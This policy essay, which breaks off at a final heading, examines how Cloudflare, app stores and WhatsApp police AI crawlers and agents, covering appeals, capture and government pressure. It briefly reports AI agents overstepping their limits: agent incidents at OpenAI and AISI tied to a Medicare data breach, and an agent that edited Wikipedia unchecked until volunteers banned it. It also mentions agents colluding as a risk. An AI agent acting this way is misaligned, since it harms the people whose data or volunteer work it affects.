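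Verification would start with the customer's identity. The provider would then work out what kind of job the customer was running, for example whether it was training a model, and add up how much computing it used. A rough sum for a training run is:

```
operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds
```

Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the customer uses 40% of that capacity. One chip then performs about 10^21 operations in a 30-day month. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as an interim threshold for reporting a model. The customer would need about 96,000 chips to reach that threshold in a month.

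A provider would almost certainly notice an order of that size, although a customer might split the work between several companies. But an undressing service can run a downloaded model on a single chip, so a scheme built around the largest training runs would not cover it. Identity checks might still help if providers applied them to small customers too, because they would make it harder for banned groups to open new accounts. Every small customer would then have to prove their identity, including those with good reasons for anonymity.

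The scheme would not have prevented the two agent incidents either. OpenAI and AISI are well-known organisations and had good reason to do the work they were doing. The problem was how particular agents behaved during that work. Only the proposal's record keeping might have helped, by giving victims evidence that did not come from the agent's operator.

The United States came close to adopting part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The proposed rule does not seem to have taken effect, and no government appears to have adopted the full scheme.

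Australia has since focused on AI developers instead. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach but did not release the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

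A deadline would have addressed the four weeks OpenAI took to send its email, but not the eight weeks before it noticed the breach. Australia would depend less on what the developer finds and chooses to report if it also required cloud providers to keep traffic records for high-risk AI tests and release them to a victim's investigators.

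## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and correcting mistakes

On the night of 3 August 2026, Apple briefly removed the messaging app Telegram from its store. According to PPC Land, someone had planted illegal content on Telegram and reported it anonymously. Telegram is well known enough to have such a decision reviewed quickly. The operator of a small crawler, or a developer with few users, depends much more on whether the enforcer gives reasons and hears appeals.

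### What a fair procedure contains

Suppose Cloudflare removes a library's archive crawler from its verified bots, believing that the crawler ignored "crawl-delay" lines in robots.txt. A fair procedure would have seven parts:

1. A published rule. The library could have read beforehand that ignoring crawl-delay can lead to removal.
2. Notice. Cloudflare tells the library about the removal, before it takes effect if possible.
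3. Reasons. Cloudflare names the rule and gives its evidence, such as the dates and websites involved.
4. A hearing. The library can answer, perhaps by showing that an impostor was using the crawler's name.
5. An independent reviewer. Someone who did not make the decision, and preferably does not work for Cloudflare, considers the answer.
6. Correction. If the library is right, Cloudflare restores the crawler everywhere the removal took effect.
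7. Public figures. Cloudflare publishes how many bots it removes, how many operators appeal and how many of them succeed.

An enforcer can't always give notice before it acts. If the crawler is overloading websites, Cloudflare has good reason to block it at once and hear the library's side afterwards, as long as it does so soon.

### Four companies against the list

The table compares how Cloudflare treats bot operators, how the CDN Akamai treats customers when someone complains about their content, and how Apple and Google treat app developers.

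| Step | Cloudflare (bots) | Akamai (customers) | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly vague | Yes |
| Notice | For applications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons | For rejected applications | Passes on the complaint | Yes | Yes |
| Hearing | Resubmission, or an email to support | Customer can contest the complaint | Appeal | Appeal |
| Independent reviewer | None described | None described | A board inside Apple | A different Google reviewer, then outside mediation in the UK |
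| Correction | By resubmission | Not described | Restores apps and accounts | Restores apps and accounts |
| Public figures | None on refused bots | Cases, without outcomes | Appeals and outcomes | EU reports, with UK figures being added |

Since 28 August 2026, bot operators who apply for a Cloudflare listing have been able to see the status of their application and the reason for a rejection, then edit the application and resubmit it. Before then, they had no easy way to learn what had happened to it. Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, reports that operators compared applying to a "black box". Cloudflare also automated many of the checks because yearly applications had grown about sevenfold since 2023. It has not set a target for how long a review should take (PPC Land, 2026).

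By October, Cloudflare had not updated its policy page to match. According to that page, the dashboard doesn't show the reason for a rejection, and operators should ask support.

These improvements help applicants more than they help operators who lose a listing. The policy gives grounds for removal but does not describe advance notice, a duty to share evidence or an appeal. Laxman promises, without giving dates, tools for managing a live entry and, later, a way for operators to ask websites for access. Hogg and Hwang (2025) object in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* that Cloudflare updates its list of blocked AI bots unilaterally, without transparency or public oversight. The new dashboard addresses only a small part of that objection.

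Cloudflare treats customers better when it hosts their content. For copyright complaints, it notifies the customer, removes the material, and restores it if the customer sends a valid counter-notice. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 lists more than 415,000 phishing actions and 840 counter-notices and appeals about phishing, but not how many of the 840 succeeded. Cloudflare also reports that it did not voluntarily terminate service to any customers that year. It does not report how many bots it delisted, although it delisted at least one, Perplexity.

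Akamai forwards many complaints to the customer, who can contest them within a deadline. If the customer doesn't reply, Akamai can restrict the content automatically. Akamai's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports an average of five days to act on complaints about hosted content. It also counts 402 cases from the EU in Akamai's internal handling system but doesn't give their outcomes. It doesn't cover visitors that Akamai's bot detection turned away.

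### Appeals to the app stores

Apple and Google have made firmer promises, partly because the UK's competition regulator pressed them. Under Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), in force since 1 April, the company must explain each rejection and let the developer appeal "as a matter of right" to its App Review Board. Developers can also challenge the guideline itself. But explanations must be specific to be useful, and some developers have complained of repeated rejections with identical wording.

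Google (2026) promises that someone who took no part in the original decision will handle each appeal. If the appeal fails, a UK developer can ask for mediation by the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution, an outside body. The result is not binding, and Google may refuse to take part if its own evidence shows that the developer is clearly breaking the rules. Google could therefore refuse mediation to a developer who disputes that evidence.

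Apple publishes more about appeals than the CDNs do. The worldwide figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and PPC Land reported the EU figures for 2026. The last row is from Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which covers complaints under an EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses.

| Appeals against | Period | Number | Wholly or partly successful |
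|---|---|---|---|
| App removals, worldwide | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 (1.6%) |
| Developer account terminations, worldwide | 2025 | 10,127 | 499 (4.9%) |
| Removals and reduced visibility, EU | January to June 2026 | 828 | 268 (32%) |
| Account suspensions and terminations, EU | January to June 2026 | 370 | 8 (2.2%) |
| App and account decisions, EU business complaints | July 2024 to July 2025 | 48 | 5 (10%) |

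The gap between 1.6% and 32% probably reflects different kinds of cases. The EU category may include items such as customer reviews, while Apple says most of the apps in the worldwide appeals involved fraud or illegality. Because Apple decided every appeal, a low success rate could mean either that it rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely admits them.

Outside review would help, but few people use it. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that online platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. Outside dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases. None of the EU complaints about Apple's store in the first half of 2026 went to such a body. Apple could instead pay an outside reviewer to examine a random sample of rejected appeals each year and publish how often the reviewer disagreed.

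### What each injured party can do today

Enforcement mistakes also harm people who have no account with the enforcer.

| Who | Possible wrong | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Cloudflare rejects or delists its crawler | Resubmit, contact support, or ask each website to admit it |
| Website owner | A faulty detector turns away customers | Change settings, contact support, or move to another CDN |
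| User of an AI agent | A website refuses the agent | Visit in person, or complain to the website |
| Researcher | Blocks leave gaps in a study | Report the gaps, or ask each website for access |
| Archive | Cloudflare classes its crawler as collecting training data | Ask for a different class, with no right of appeal |

The user of an agent is in the weakest position. The website's staff may have turned on a CDN setting without knowing that it blocked agents, so they might not be able to explain the refusal. The CDN has the records but has no relationship with the user.

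A decision about a bot can create extra work for website owners who don't run it. *Cloudflare Verified Bot status*, a request on the feedback site of Uptime.com, describes how one customer dealt with the website monitoring service's lack of verified status. To let the service's checks through, the customer had to maintain a list of 322 network addresses, add a secret code to every check and write exceptions to its own security rules. Every other affected customer would have to do the same separately.

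### The outage of 18 November 2025

A complaints procedure is little use when one fault affects many websites at once. Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began in its bot-management system, which scores how likely each visitor is to be a person. The system depends on a "feature file", a list of the traits that a machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it across its whole network to keep up with new bots.

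Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure the same day. Times are in UTC.

1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the feature file began to return duplicate entries.
2. The file grew beyond 200 traits, the most that the software handling visits could accept. Cloudflare was normally using about 60.
3. From 11:28 the newer version of that software crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave everyone a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked people.
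4. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack.
5. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files. An earlier file restored most traffic by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks, saw the same thing from outside: the errors appeared when Cloudflare's bot management tried to evaluate requests.

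Many website owners couldn't turn off Cloudflare's bot detection themselves, because logging in to the dashboard required Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Krebs on Security (2025) advised companies to check afterwards what emergency changes their staff had made and whether there was a plan to undo them. A separate Cloudflare login for suspending bot detection would have given owners a safer option.

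A less visible fault the next spring lasted much longer. Two of Cloudflare's detection rules began wrongly flagging traffic before 1 April 2026. Cloudflare began investigating on 5 May and closed the incident on 18 May, according to its *Bot Management Issues* (2026). A crash is obvious within minutes, but a visitor who is wrongly flagged often doesn't know why a page won't load and has nobody to tell. If block pages had included a simple way to report a mistake, Cloudflare might have noticed the fault weeks earlier.

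Cloudflare switched those two rules back on gradually. Releasing every new feature file gradually too would limit the damage from a bad one, but Cloudflare would react more slowly to new bots.

### Which legal duties reach whom

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties according to what an online company does. A hosting provider must give reasons when it restricts a user's material for being illegal or breaking its terms. Online platforms, including app stores, must usually also hear complaints free of charge, and they may not let software alone decide them. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. ADR Center's *App removed from Google Play or developer account terminated* explains how developers can bring such a case against Google.

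The largest platforms must also have an independent audit every year. In their audit reports, Apple (2025) and Google asserted that their stores had complied in all material respects, apart from exceptions listed in an attachment.

The Digital Services Act's rules on reasons and complaints protect people whose own material a company has restricted, so they don't apply when a content delivery network (CDN) refuses a visitor. A crawler that requests a page hasn't supplied any material, so the CDN doesn't have to tell the crawler's operator why it refused. The developer of an undressing app that Apple removes therefore has more procedural rights in the EU than a library whose crawler Cloudflare delists.

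The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to a few very large companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Apple lost a court challenge to its designation in July 2026. Gatekeepers must give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to their app stores, search engines and social networks, and offer a way to settle disputes. The fair-access duty doesn't cover how a CDN treats crawlers.

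US law leaves private companies much more discretion. Pattison and colleagues say platforms and security providers have practically unlimited freedom to block AI agents. No general rule requires them to give reasons or hear an appeal. Competition law offers little help because firms generally have no duty to aid competitors, as the Supreme Court affirmed in a 2004 case about the phone company Verizon. A developer or customer can enforce whatever procedure its contract promises, but a crawler's operator often has no contract.

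### Three principles for AI agents

Pattison and colleagues want to give people who use AI agents some of the protection that these laws lack. They propose three principles.

Users should normally be able to send an agent to any service they may use themselves. Suppose a newspaper subscriber asks an agent to find every article about a planned road. On this view, the agent relies on the subscriber's right of access, as a browser does. A newspaper can object if a subscriber lends a password to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. The agent would not have bought a subscription. But it must stay within the user's instructions, so it may not also collect the articles to train its maker's model.

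Websites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. But where a person could visit anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without saying who. If a CDN's default setting blocked the agent, the CDN should probably write the explanation.

Under the principle of proportional restriction, platforms may restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the mildest means that work. They need evidence about the kind of agent they restrict, and the restriction must not do more harm than good. Fraud, privacy and the cost of running servers are acceptable grounds, but protecting a company's competitive position is not. Pattison and colleagues think protecting advertising income may not be acceptable either, because people are already free to use ad blockers.

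Under these principles, a shop could limit how many pages an agent opens in a minute. It would need evidence to ban all agents, and it could not ban them just to steer customers to its own assistant.

### Turning the principles into law

Pattison and colleagues would start with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC can act against deceptive practices. A company that sells a subscription and quietly blocks the subscriber's agent may be deceiving the customer if knowing about the block would have affected the decision to buy. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, when the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

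Pattison and colleagues don't expect the FTC to create a general right to use agents, because appeals courts have recently struck down some of its broader rules. Competition law might still apply to a company that redesigns its website solely to shut out rival agents. They compare this with a 1998 case in which a court ruled against the medical firm C.R. Bard for altering a biopsy device so that competitors' needles no longer fitted.

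They would rely on legislation for anything wider. They think the most achievable law would set common standards for identifying agents and require websites to disclose restrictions. Congress or the states could also limit blanket blocking by platforms that promote their own agents. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft with similar aims, the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026.

The disclosure rule seems the best place to begin. It would place little burden on websites, would not force them to admit anyone, and would show lawmakers how common unexplained blocking is before they decide whether to go further.

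### Objections to the principles

Some critics say agents use a website's resources without looking at its advertisements. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Pattison and colleagues reply that websites could still restrict agents to control costs, and that agents could make small payments for what they read. They also find the complaint unconvincing from large platforms that took readers and revenue from publishers. That last point is a fair answer to a big social network but not to a local newspaper, which didn't take revenue from other publishers and has little evidence so far that agents will pay.

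Companies collecting training data could also pretend to be users' agents. By one estimate based on Cloudflare's traffic, training crawlers at their peak in 2025 made 32 times as many requests as programs acting for users. Pattison and colleagues answer that agents would have to identify themselves and that collecting training data would exceed the user's authority. These rules would keep out unidentified scrapers, but an identified company could still save the pages its agents read.

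The ownership objection is harder to answer. Amazon pays for its servers and argues that it should decide who uses them. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long tolerated screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how a user receives a page. They add that platforms tend to present themselves as open and neutral when they face liability for what users do. The comparison with a screen reader works well for an agent that opens a few pages for a blind customer, but less well for one that checks thousands of prices, which no customer would do by hand.

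Agents could also overwhelm sites that depend on volunteers. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia pages and wrote new ones until volunteers noticed and banned it. Pattison and colleagues think the ban fits their principles because Wikipedia could point to a real burden on its reviewers. They also accept that some online spaces, such as support groups, may need to keep agents out altogether.

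They are less certain about other risks, such as agents colluding or people with better agents gaining at everyone else's expense. The principles also leave out some people whom CDNs block. Archives that run crawlers and researchers who run surveys aren't acting for a user with an account, so they couldn't rely on delegation.

### How long a public regulator takes

A public regulator usually has to follow most of the steps on the checklist when it deals with the companies it regulates. It has to publish its powers, explain a proposed decision, consider the replies and defend the final decision in court if someone appeals. These steps take time, as two recent cases about app stores show.

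| Stage | UK: Apple's and Google's mobile platforms | EU: Google Play's rules on directing users to outside offers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | January 2025 | 25 March 2024 |
| Intermediate step | Designation on 22 October 2025, after consultation | Preliminary findings on 19 March 2025 |
| Result | Commitments in force on 1 April 2026 | €430 million fine on 23 July 2026 |
| Time taken | About 15 months | About 28 months |

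The UK dates come from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the EU dates from Digital Policy Alert. In the EU case, Google had 60 days to comply and could appeal, according to Android Authority's *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (2026). In the UK, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments and kept formal requirements in reserve if the commitments fail. PPC Land criticised the version proposed in February for leaving the companies wide discretion and keeping Apple's review team inside Apple.

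Cloudflare can't take 28 months to decide a case about a crawler. An operator can change a crawler's name and addresses in a day, so the one under investigation might no longer exist by then. Cloudflare could act quickly and still give the operator a hearing by suspending the bot immediately, sending the evidence that day and deciding any appeal within two weeks. If the facts were still in dispute, an outside engineer could examine both sides' traffic records. Such a review would have been useful when Perplexity claimed that Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's.

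Cloudflare could afford this. Its directory contains hundreds of bots, while Apple handled more than 26,000 appeals against app removals in a year.

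## Guarding against commercial interest and government pressure

An appeal can correct a mistaken decision, but it helps little when the rule itself favours one party. Suppose Cloudflare wrote its rules so that agents using its own browser service got through more often than agents using a rival's. Even if it decided every appeal correctly under those rules, its enforcement would still serve Cloudflare instead of the websites.

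The pressure can come from the enforcer's own products, its large customers, the AI companies it polices, or governments. Each would leave different evidence.

| Source of pressure | Evidence that would show capture |
|---|---|
| The enforcer's own products | Its product gets access that it denies to a rival's equivalent |
| Large customers | It changes a rule at their request, and smaller customers lose by it |
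| AI companies it polices | Its business partners get milder penalties for the same conduct |
| Governments | It removes something after an official's private demand, without a court order or a published rule that fits |

A motive alone is weak evidence, since nearly every infrastructure company has a commercial interest in how it treats AI.

### Cloudflare's own agents

Cloudflare sells website owners tools for blocking and charging bots, and it sells developers tools for running them. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe several of these products, including a payment gateway and Kitesurf, a browser built for agents. They call Cloudflare a neutral layer and promise that it has "no privileged path" that its customers can't use. They also warn website owners that blocking an agent can mean blocking a customer, even though Cloudflare sells blocking tools.

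The public evidence partly supports the promise. Cloudflare put its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, on its signed agents list, but it also listed competitors such as Browserbase. Lee reported that Browser Rendering always got a bot score of 1, the lowest, which marks traffic as automated. It also did not qualify as a verified bot under the rules at the time. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which runs on Browser Rendering, did qualify because Cloudflare directs the scanner's requests.

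Cloudflare's decision in August 2026 to drop its planned default block on agents is harder to interpret, because it suited both Cloudflare, which sells tools for agents, and shops that want agents to place orders. The timing therefore doesn't prove that Cloudflare acted out of commercial interest. Cloudflare could provide better evidence by publishing how often its customers admit Browser Rendering compared with Browserbase.

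Apple and Google have a similar conflict, because they review AI apps that compete with their own assistants. Apple's dispute with the makers of app-building tools raised suspicions of favouritism but did not confirm them.

### WhatsApp's ban on other companies' chatbots

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, provides much stronger evidence of a company favouring its own product. Many businesses depend on WhatsApp to reach customers, although it is not a CDN, hosting provider or app store. They connect their systems to it through an interface, the WhatsApp Business API. AI companies used the same interface to offer assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia inside WhatsApp.

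In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp interface. A decision by the Italian Competition Authority quotes the clause, under which Meta determines "in its sole discretion" which services count as AI providers. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | The ban starts for AI companies not yet on WhatsApp |
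| December 2025 | Italy orders Meta to suspend the new terms, and the European Commission opens an investigation |
| January 2026 | Brazil suspends the terms. On 15 January the ban reaches AI companies already on WhatsApp elsewhere |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rival assistants in Europe for a fee. Brazil's competition tribunal upholds its order |
| April 2026 | The Brazilian tribunal upholds a daily fine of 250,000 reais because Meta has started charging there too |
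| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |

Meta argued in Brazil that chatbots could overload its systems and that AI companies did not need WhatsApp to compete. CADE, the Brazilian competition authority, replied that excluding every outside assistant was disproportionate. Meta also argued that the order did not forbid charging and that its fee was reasonable. CADE reported that the tribunal disagreed, because the chatbots had previously operated without that fee and a high enough price can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban.

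The European Commission reasoned similarly in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It found "at first sight" that Meta had a dominant position in messaging and was abusing it, and that waiting for a final decision could do irreparable harm. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain, the need for access and the fee.

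Meta has a reasonable complaint about the remedy. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's objection that OpenAI and other very large firms would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for. Commissioner Teresa Ribera called the fee unsustainable for competitors but, as Chan notes, gave no further details. A modest fee based on Meta's costs might have met both concerns. The Commission instead restored the earlier terms, which was easier to enforce quickly but may be too generous to the largest AI companies.

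The order is also provisional, lasting until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). It was only the Commission's second interim order under its current powers, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. An EU court suspended an interim order in 2001 (Steptoe, *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*), so Meta's appeal could succeed. The court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

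*Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reports that Italy closed its own case on 8 June. The closure did not clear Meta, because Italy dropped the case only after the Commission had extended its own investigation to Italy.

Regulators can look for the pattern in Meta's case. Meta exempted its own assistant from a ban, offered a technical reason that several authorities found unconvincing, and replaced the ban with a charge when they objected. Cloudflare's pay per crawl is less open to this kind of abuse because each website sets its own price. The risk would grow if Cloudflare set the prices or waived them for agents running on its own browser.

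### Large customers and AI partners

Cloudflare's customers include publishers that want AI companies to pay for training on their work. When Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, its chief, Prince, announced the change as a joint step with leading publishers and AI companies. Prince also has a personal tie to publishing. According to The Torment Nexus, he and his wife bought their local newspaper in Park City, Utah, to keep good reporting there.

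None of this shows that publishers captured the rule. Many small site owners also wanted a block, including the artists who told Liu and colleagues that they would refuse crawlers. Capture by large customers would be more plausible if Cloudflare kept the useful controls for those who pay most. It has sometimes done so at first. In 2025 it promised only its Enterprise customers a setting for treating signed agents as a group, but by July 2026 site owners on free plans could also control agents.

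Cloudflare also does business with the AI companies it polices. It needs them as buyers in pay per crawl, and it described OpenAI as a partner when ChatGPT agent joined its list. A critic could point out that Cloudflare delisted Perplexity, a fairly small company, but nobody has reported a similar penalty for OpenAI, even though ChatGPT-User often ignored robots.txt in late 2025.

But Cloudflare says that Perplexity disguised its crawler, whereas OpenAI's fetcher identified itself, so site owners could still block it. A fair comparison needs two companies that broke the same rule in the same way. If Cloudflare published every delisting and formal warning, outsiders could look for such pairs. They could also check whether changes that suit a large operator, such as the "Accountable" label for some mixed-use crawlers, are open to small operators on the same terms.

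### When persuasion becomes coercion

A government that can't lawfully ban something may ask an infrastructure company to remove it instead. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government may do to speech but does not stop a private company from removing an app. Officials may criticise companies and urge them to act, but it is hard to decide when a request becomes an unlawful threat.

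The Supreme Court addressed government pressure on private companies in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. It alleged that she had offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not use the threat of government power to make it suppress speech the official dislikes.

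Courts consider four things in particular:

1. The official's choice of words and tone.
2. Whether the official has power over the company.
3. Whether the company understood the request as a threat.
4. Whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

No single factor settles a case, and winning can be hard even with good evidence. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because earlier cases had not made the law clear enough.

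### Apple's removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents to other users nearby. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that Apple remove the app and that Apple had complied. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. Apple could remove an AI app in the same way, though ICEBlock was not one.

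Apple may have had a real concern, because a week earlier a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps that tracked agents. But Apple had approved ICEBlock months before, and the guideline it cited covers "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", which doesn't fit a map of sightings well. The developer, Joshua Aaron, pointed out that Apple still allowed apps that let drivers report police speed traps.

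The evidence on the *Vullo* factors points towards coercion but does not prove it. Bondi used the word "demanding". The Justice Department had great power over Apple, which it was suing for monopolising the smartphone market. Bondi had also publicly warned Aaron to "watch out". But there is no public record of officials threatening Apple, and Apple has not said it felt threatened. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025.

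Aaron's case had an unusual advantage because Bondi boasted about the demand. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials. A developer who never learns of an official's phone call cannot make that connection.

App stores and CDNs could help by telling the affected developer or website about every government request, formal or informal, and publishing the requests later. A court could allow a delay when disclosure would endanger someone or spoil an investigation. The senators who wrote to Apple and Google about Grok made their letters public, so people could at least judge whether the letters contained threats.

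### How earlier technologies lost their open rules

A company or industry body can capture a technology through its design, without any demand or broken promise. The design can determine whom the technology serves, and users may not notice that anyone made a choice. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, call this depoliticization, which means turning a question people could argue about into a technical detail. They traced it through four older technologies that were supposed to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters.

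Ad blockers, for example, once relied on a function in Google's Chrome browser that let an extension inspect each request and cancel it. In 2019 Google announced a redesign called Manifest V3, which requires extensions to give the browser a limited list of rules in advance instead. Google cited security and speed and did not ban any ad blocker. But the redesign reduced what ad blockers could do in Chrome, and Google is the largest seller of the advertising they block. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully in Firefox, which kept the older function.

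Spam filters are the closest parallel to Cloudflare's list of bots. In the 1990s volunteers kept lists of addresses that sent spam. Their criteria were fairly public, and a sender could contest a listing. As spammers became better organised, large email companies replaced much of this with software trained on their own customers' mail. People got much less spam, but a small sender whose messages disappeared could no longer find out why. Much of the coordination against spam moved to M3AAWG, an industry group with restricted membership and private meetings.

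Gamba and colleagues conclude that bodies standing between users and technology companies often settled whom these systems served, before any individual user had a say. They give three conditions under which people can keep challenging the rules:

- Outsiders can observe enough to judge the system without the company's help.
- They can put their own rules into practice on infrastructure the company doesn't control.
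- The body that sets the rules has a formal way to challenge them.

Rules for crawlers partly meet these conditions. Anyone can check a bot's signature, and a website can do so on its own server. But outsiders can't inspect the traffic records behind a delisting, and operators have no documented way to challenge Cloudflare's policy itself.

The same may be happening with AI agents. Many of them connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and gave to the new Agentic AI Foundation a year later. Anyone can propose changes to the protocol, and its maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But the foundation's governing board, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, decides on budgets and membership rules. A company's influence depends on how much it pays. User groups have no formal role, and people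 harmed by a technical decision have no procedure for contesting it.

Four cases can't establish a general law, and each has other explanations. Spam, for example, may have become too sophisticated for volunteers. Gamba and colleagues accept that their cases don't settle whether the public had to lose its ability to challenge decisions for inboxes to get cleaner. Open lists also have faults, and mistakes on EasyList, the volunteer list behind many ad blockers, could last for weeks or months. The paper is more convincing as a warning about timing, because volunteers ran the lists for years before industry bodies took over, whereas companies were running the agent foundation almost from the start.

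### Stigler's test for governments

Capture is also a risk when governments enforce the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule might be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each member of the public a few cents. The firms then have good reason to hire lobbyists, while most people have little reason to learn about the rule. Stigler thought established firms particularly valued rules that kept newcomers out.

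New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models, shows how an industry can gain from changes to a law. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies and trade groups lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
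| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The amendments clearly helped AI developers, but lobbying may not have been the only cause. Hochul wanted the law to match California's more closely, which would also make it easier to follow. The industry did not get everything it might have wanted, since the amended law allows less time for incident reports than the 15 days California allows for most of them. It also created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency Vullo once led.

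Federal regulators have retreated too. Gamba and colleagues describe a Securities and Exchange Commission proposal to apply conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms that financial firms use with investors. The commission withdrew it in 2025 after the industry objected.

The WhatsApp order deserves the same scrutiny. Competitors asked for it, and free access is worth money to them. By Ribera's account, half of the complainants were American AI companies, so the order doesn't look like it simply protects European firms. Still, an authority that listens mainly to a company's rivals can end up serving those rivals instead of users.

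The main difference is that outsiders can see and challenge more of what a state does than of what an infrastructure company does. Anyone can compare the two versions of the RAISE Act, and Meta can ask a court to annul the Commission's order. When Cloudflare changes a default, the public sees the announcement but not who asked for the change, and a crawler's operator usually cannot challenge it in court. States can also be captured, but public legislative texts and court review make capture easier to detect and sometimes to reverse.

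### Rivals to switch to

Competition protects website owners better than it protects anyone else. If Cloudflare weakened its blocking to please AI companies, a newspaper could move to Akamai or Fastly, although moving would take work. The threat of losing customers gives Cloudflare a reason to serve them well.

An agent's operator, who can't choose a website's CDN, gets no such protection. Operators could even be worse off if CDNs competed to block the most bots. Switching also has limits for users. People who want a stronger ad blocker can switch to Firefox, but their leaving doesn't change Chrome's rules.

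### Open standards

An open standard such as Web Bot Auth makes it easier to switch CDNs, because a bot's signature works with any CDN that supports the standard. A related proposal, PACT, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, would let a website vouch for a known user by issuing an anonymous token that the user's agent could show to other sites. This might help people who have good reason to stay anonymous when they use an agent.

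A standard can be public and still serve the companies that wrote it. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, tries to prevent this by directing that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict. The Agentic AI Foundation could adopt that principle and give user groups seats on its board. Neither step would help much with Cloudflare's list, because the important decisions there are about which bots to approve, not how they sign their requests.

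### Separating the businesses

A stronger remedy would bar a company from both deciding which agents are trustworthy and selling its own. Cloudflare could hand its list of trusted agents to an independent body and keep selling the software that applies it. A milder version would leave the list with Cloudflare but forbid its reviewers to share applicants' information with staff who sell competing products.

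A separate body may still lack independence. Google and advertising trade groups helped found the Coalition for Better Ads, which sets standards for acceptable advertisements, and Google then enforced those standards in Chrome. Gamba and colleagues found that the coalition had no formal representation of consumer groups and no independent review. An independent bot list would need funding that doesn't come mainly from Cloudflare or the largest AI companies, and members who represent websites, users and small operators.

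Full separation would also have a drawback. Cloudflare sees traffic to millions of websites, which helps it notice when a bot misbehaves, and an outside body would still depend on it for much of the evidence of misbehaviour. The milder version seems proportionate for now, since nobody has shown that Cloudflare favours its own browser, though Meta's conduct would justify something stronger.

### Testing for favouritism from outside

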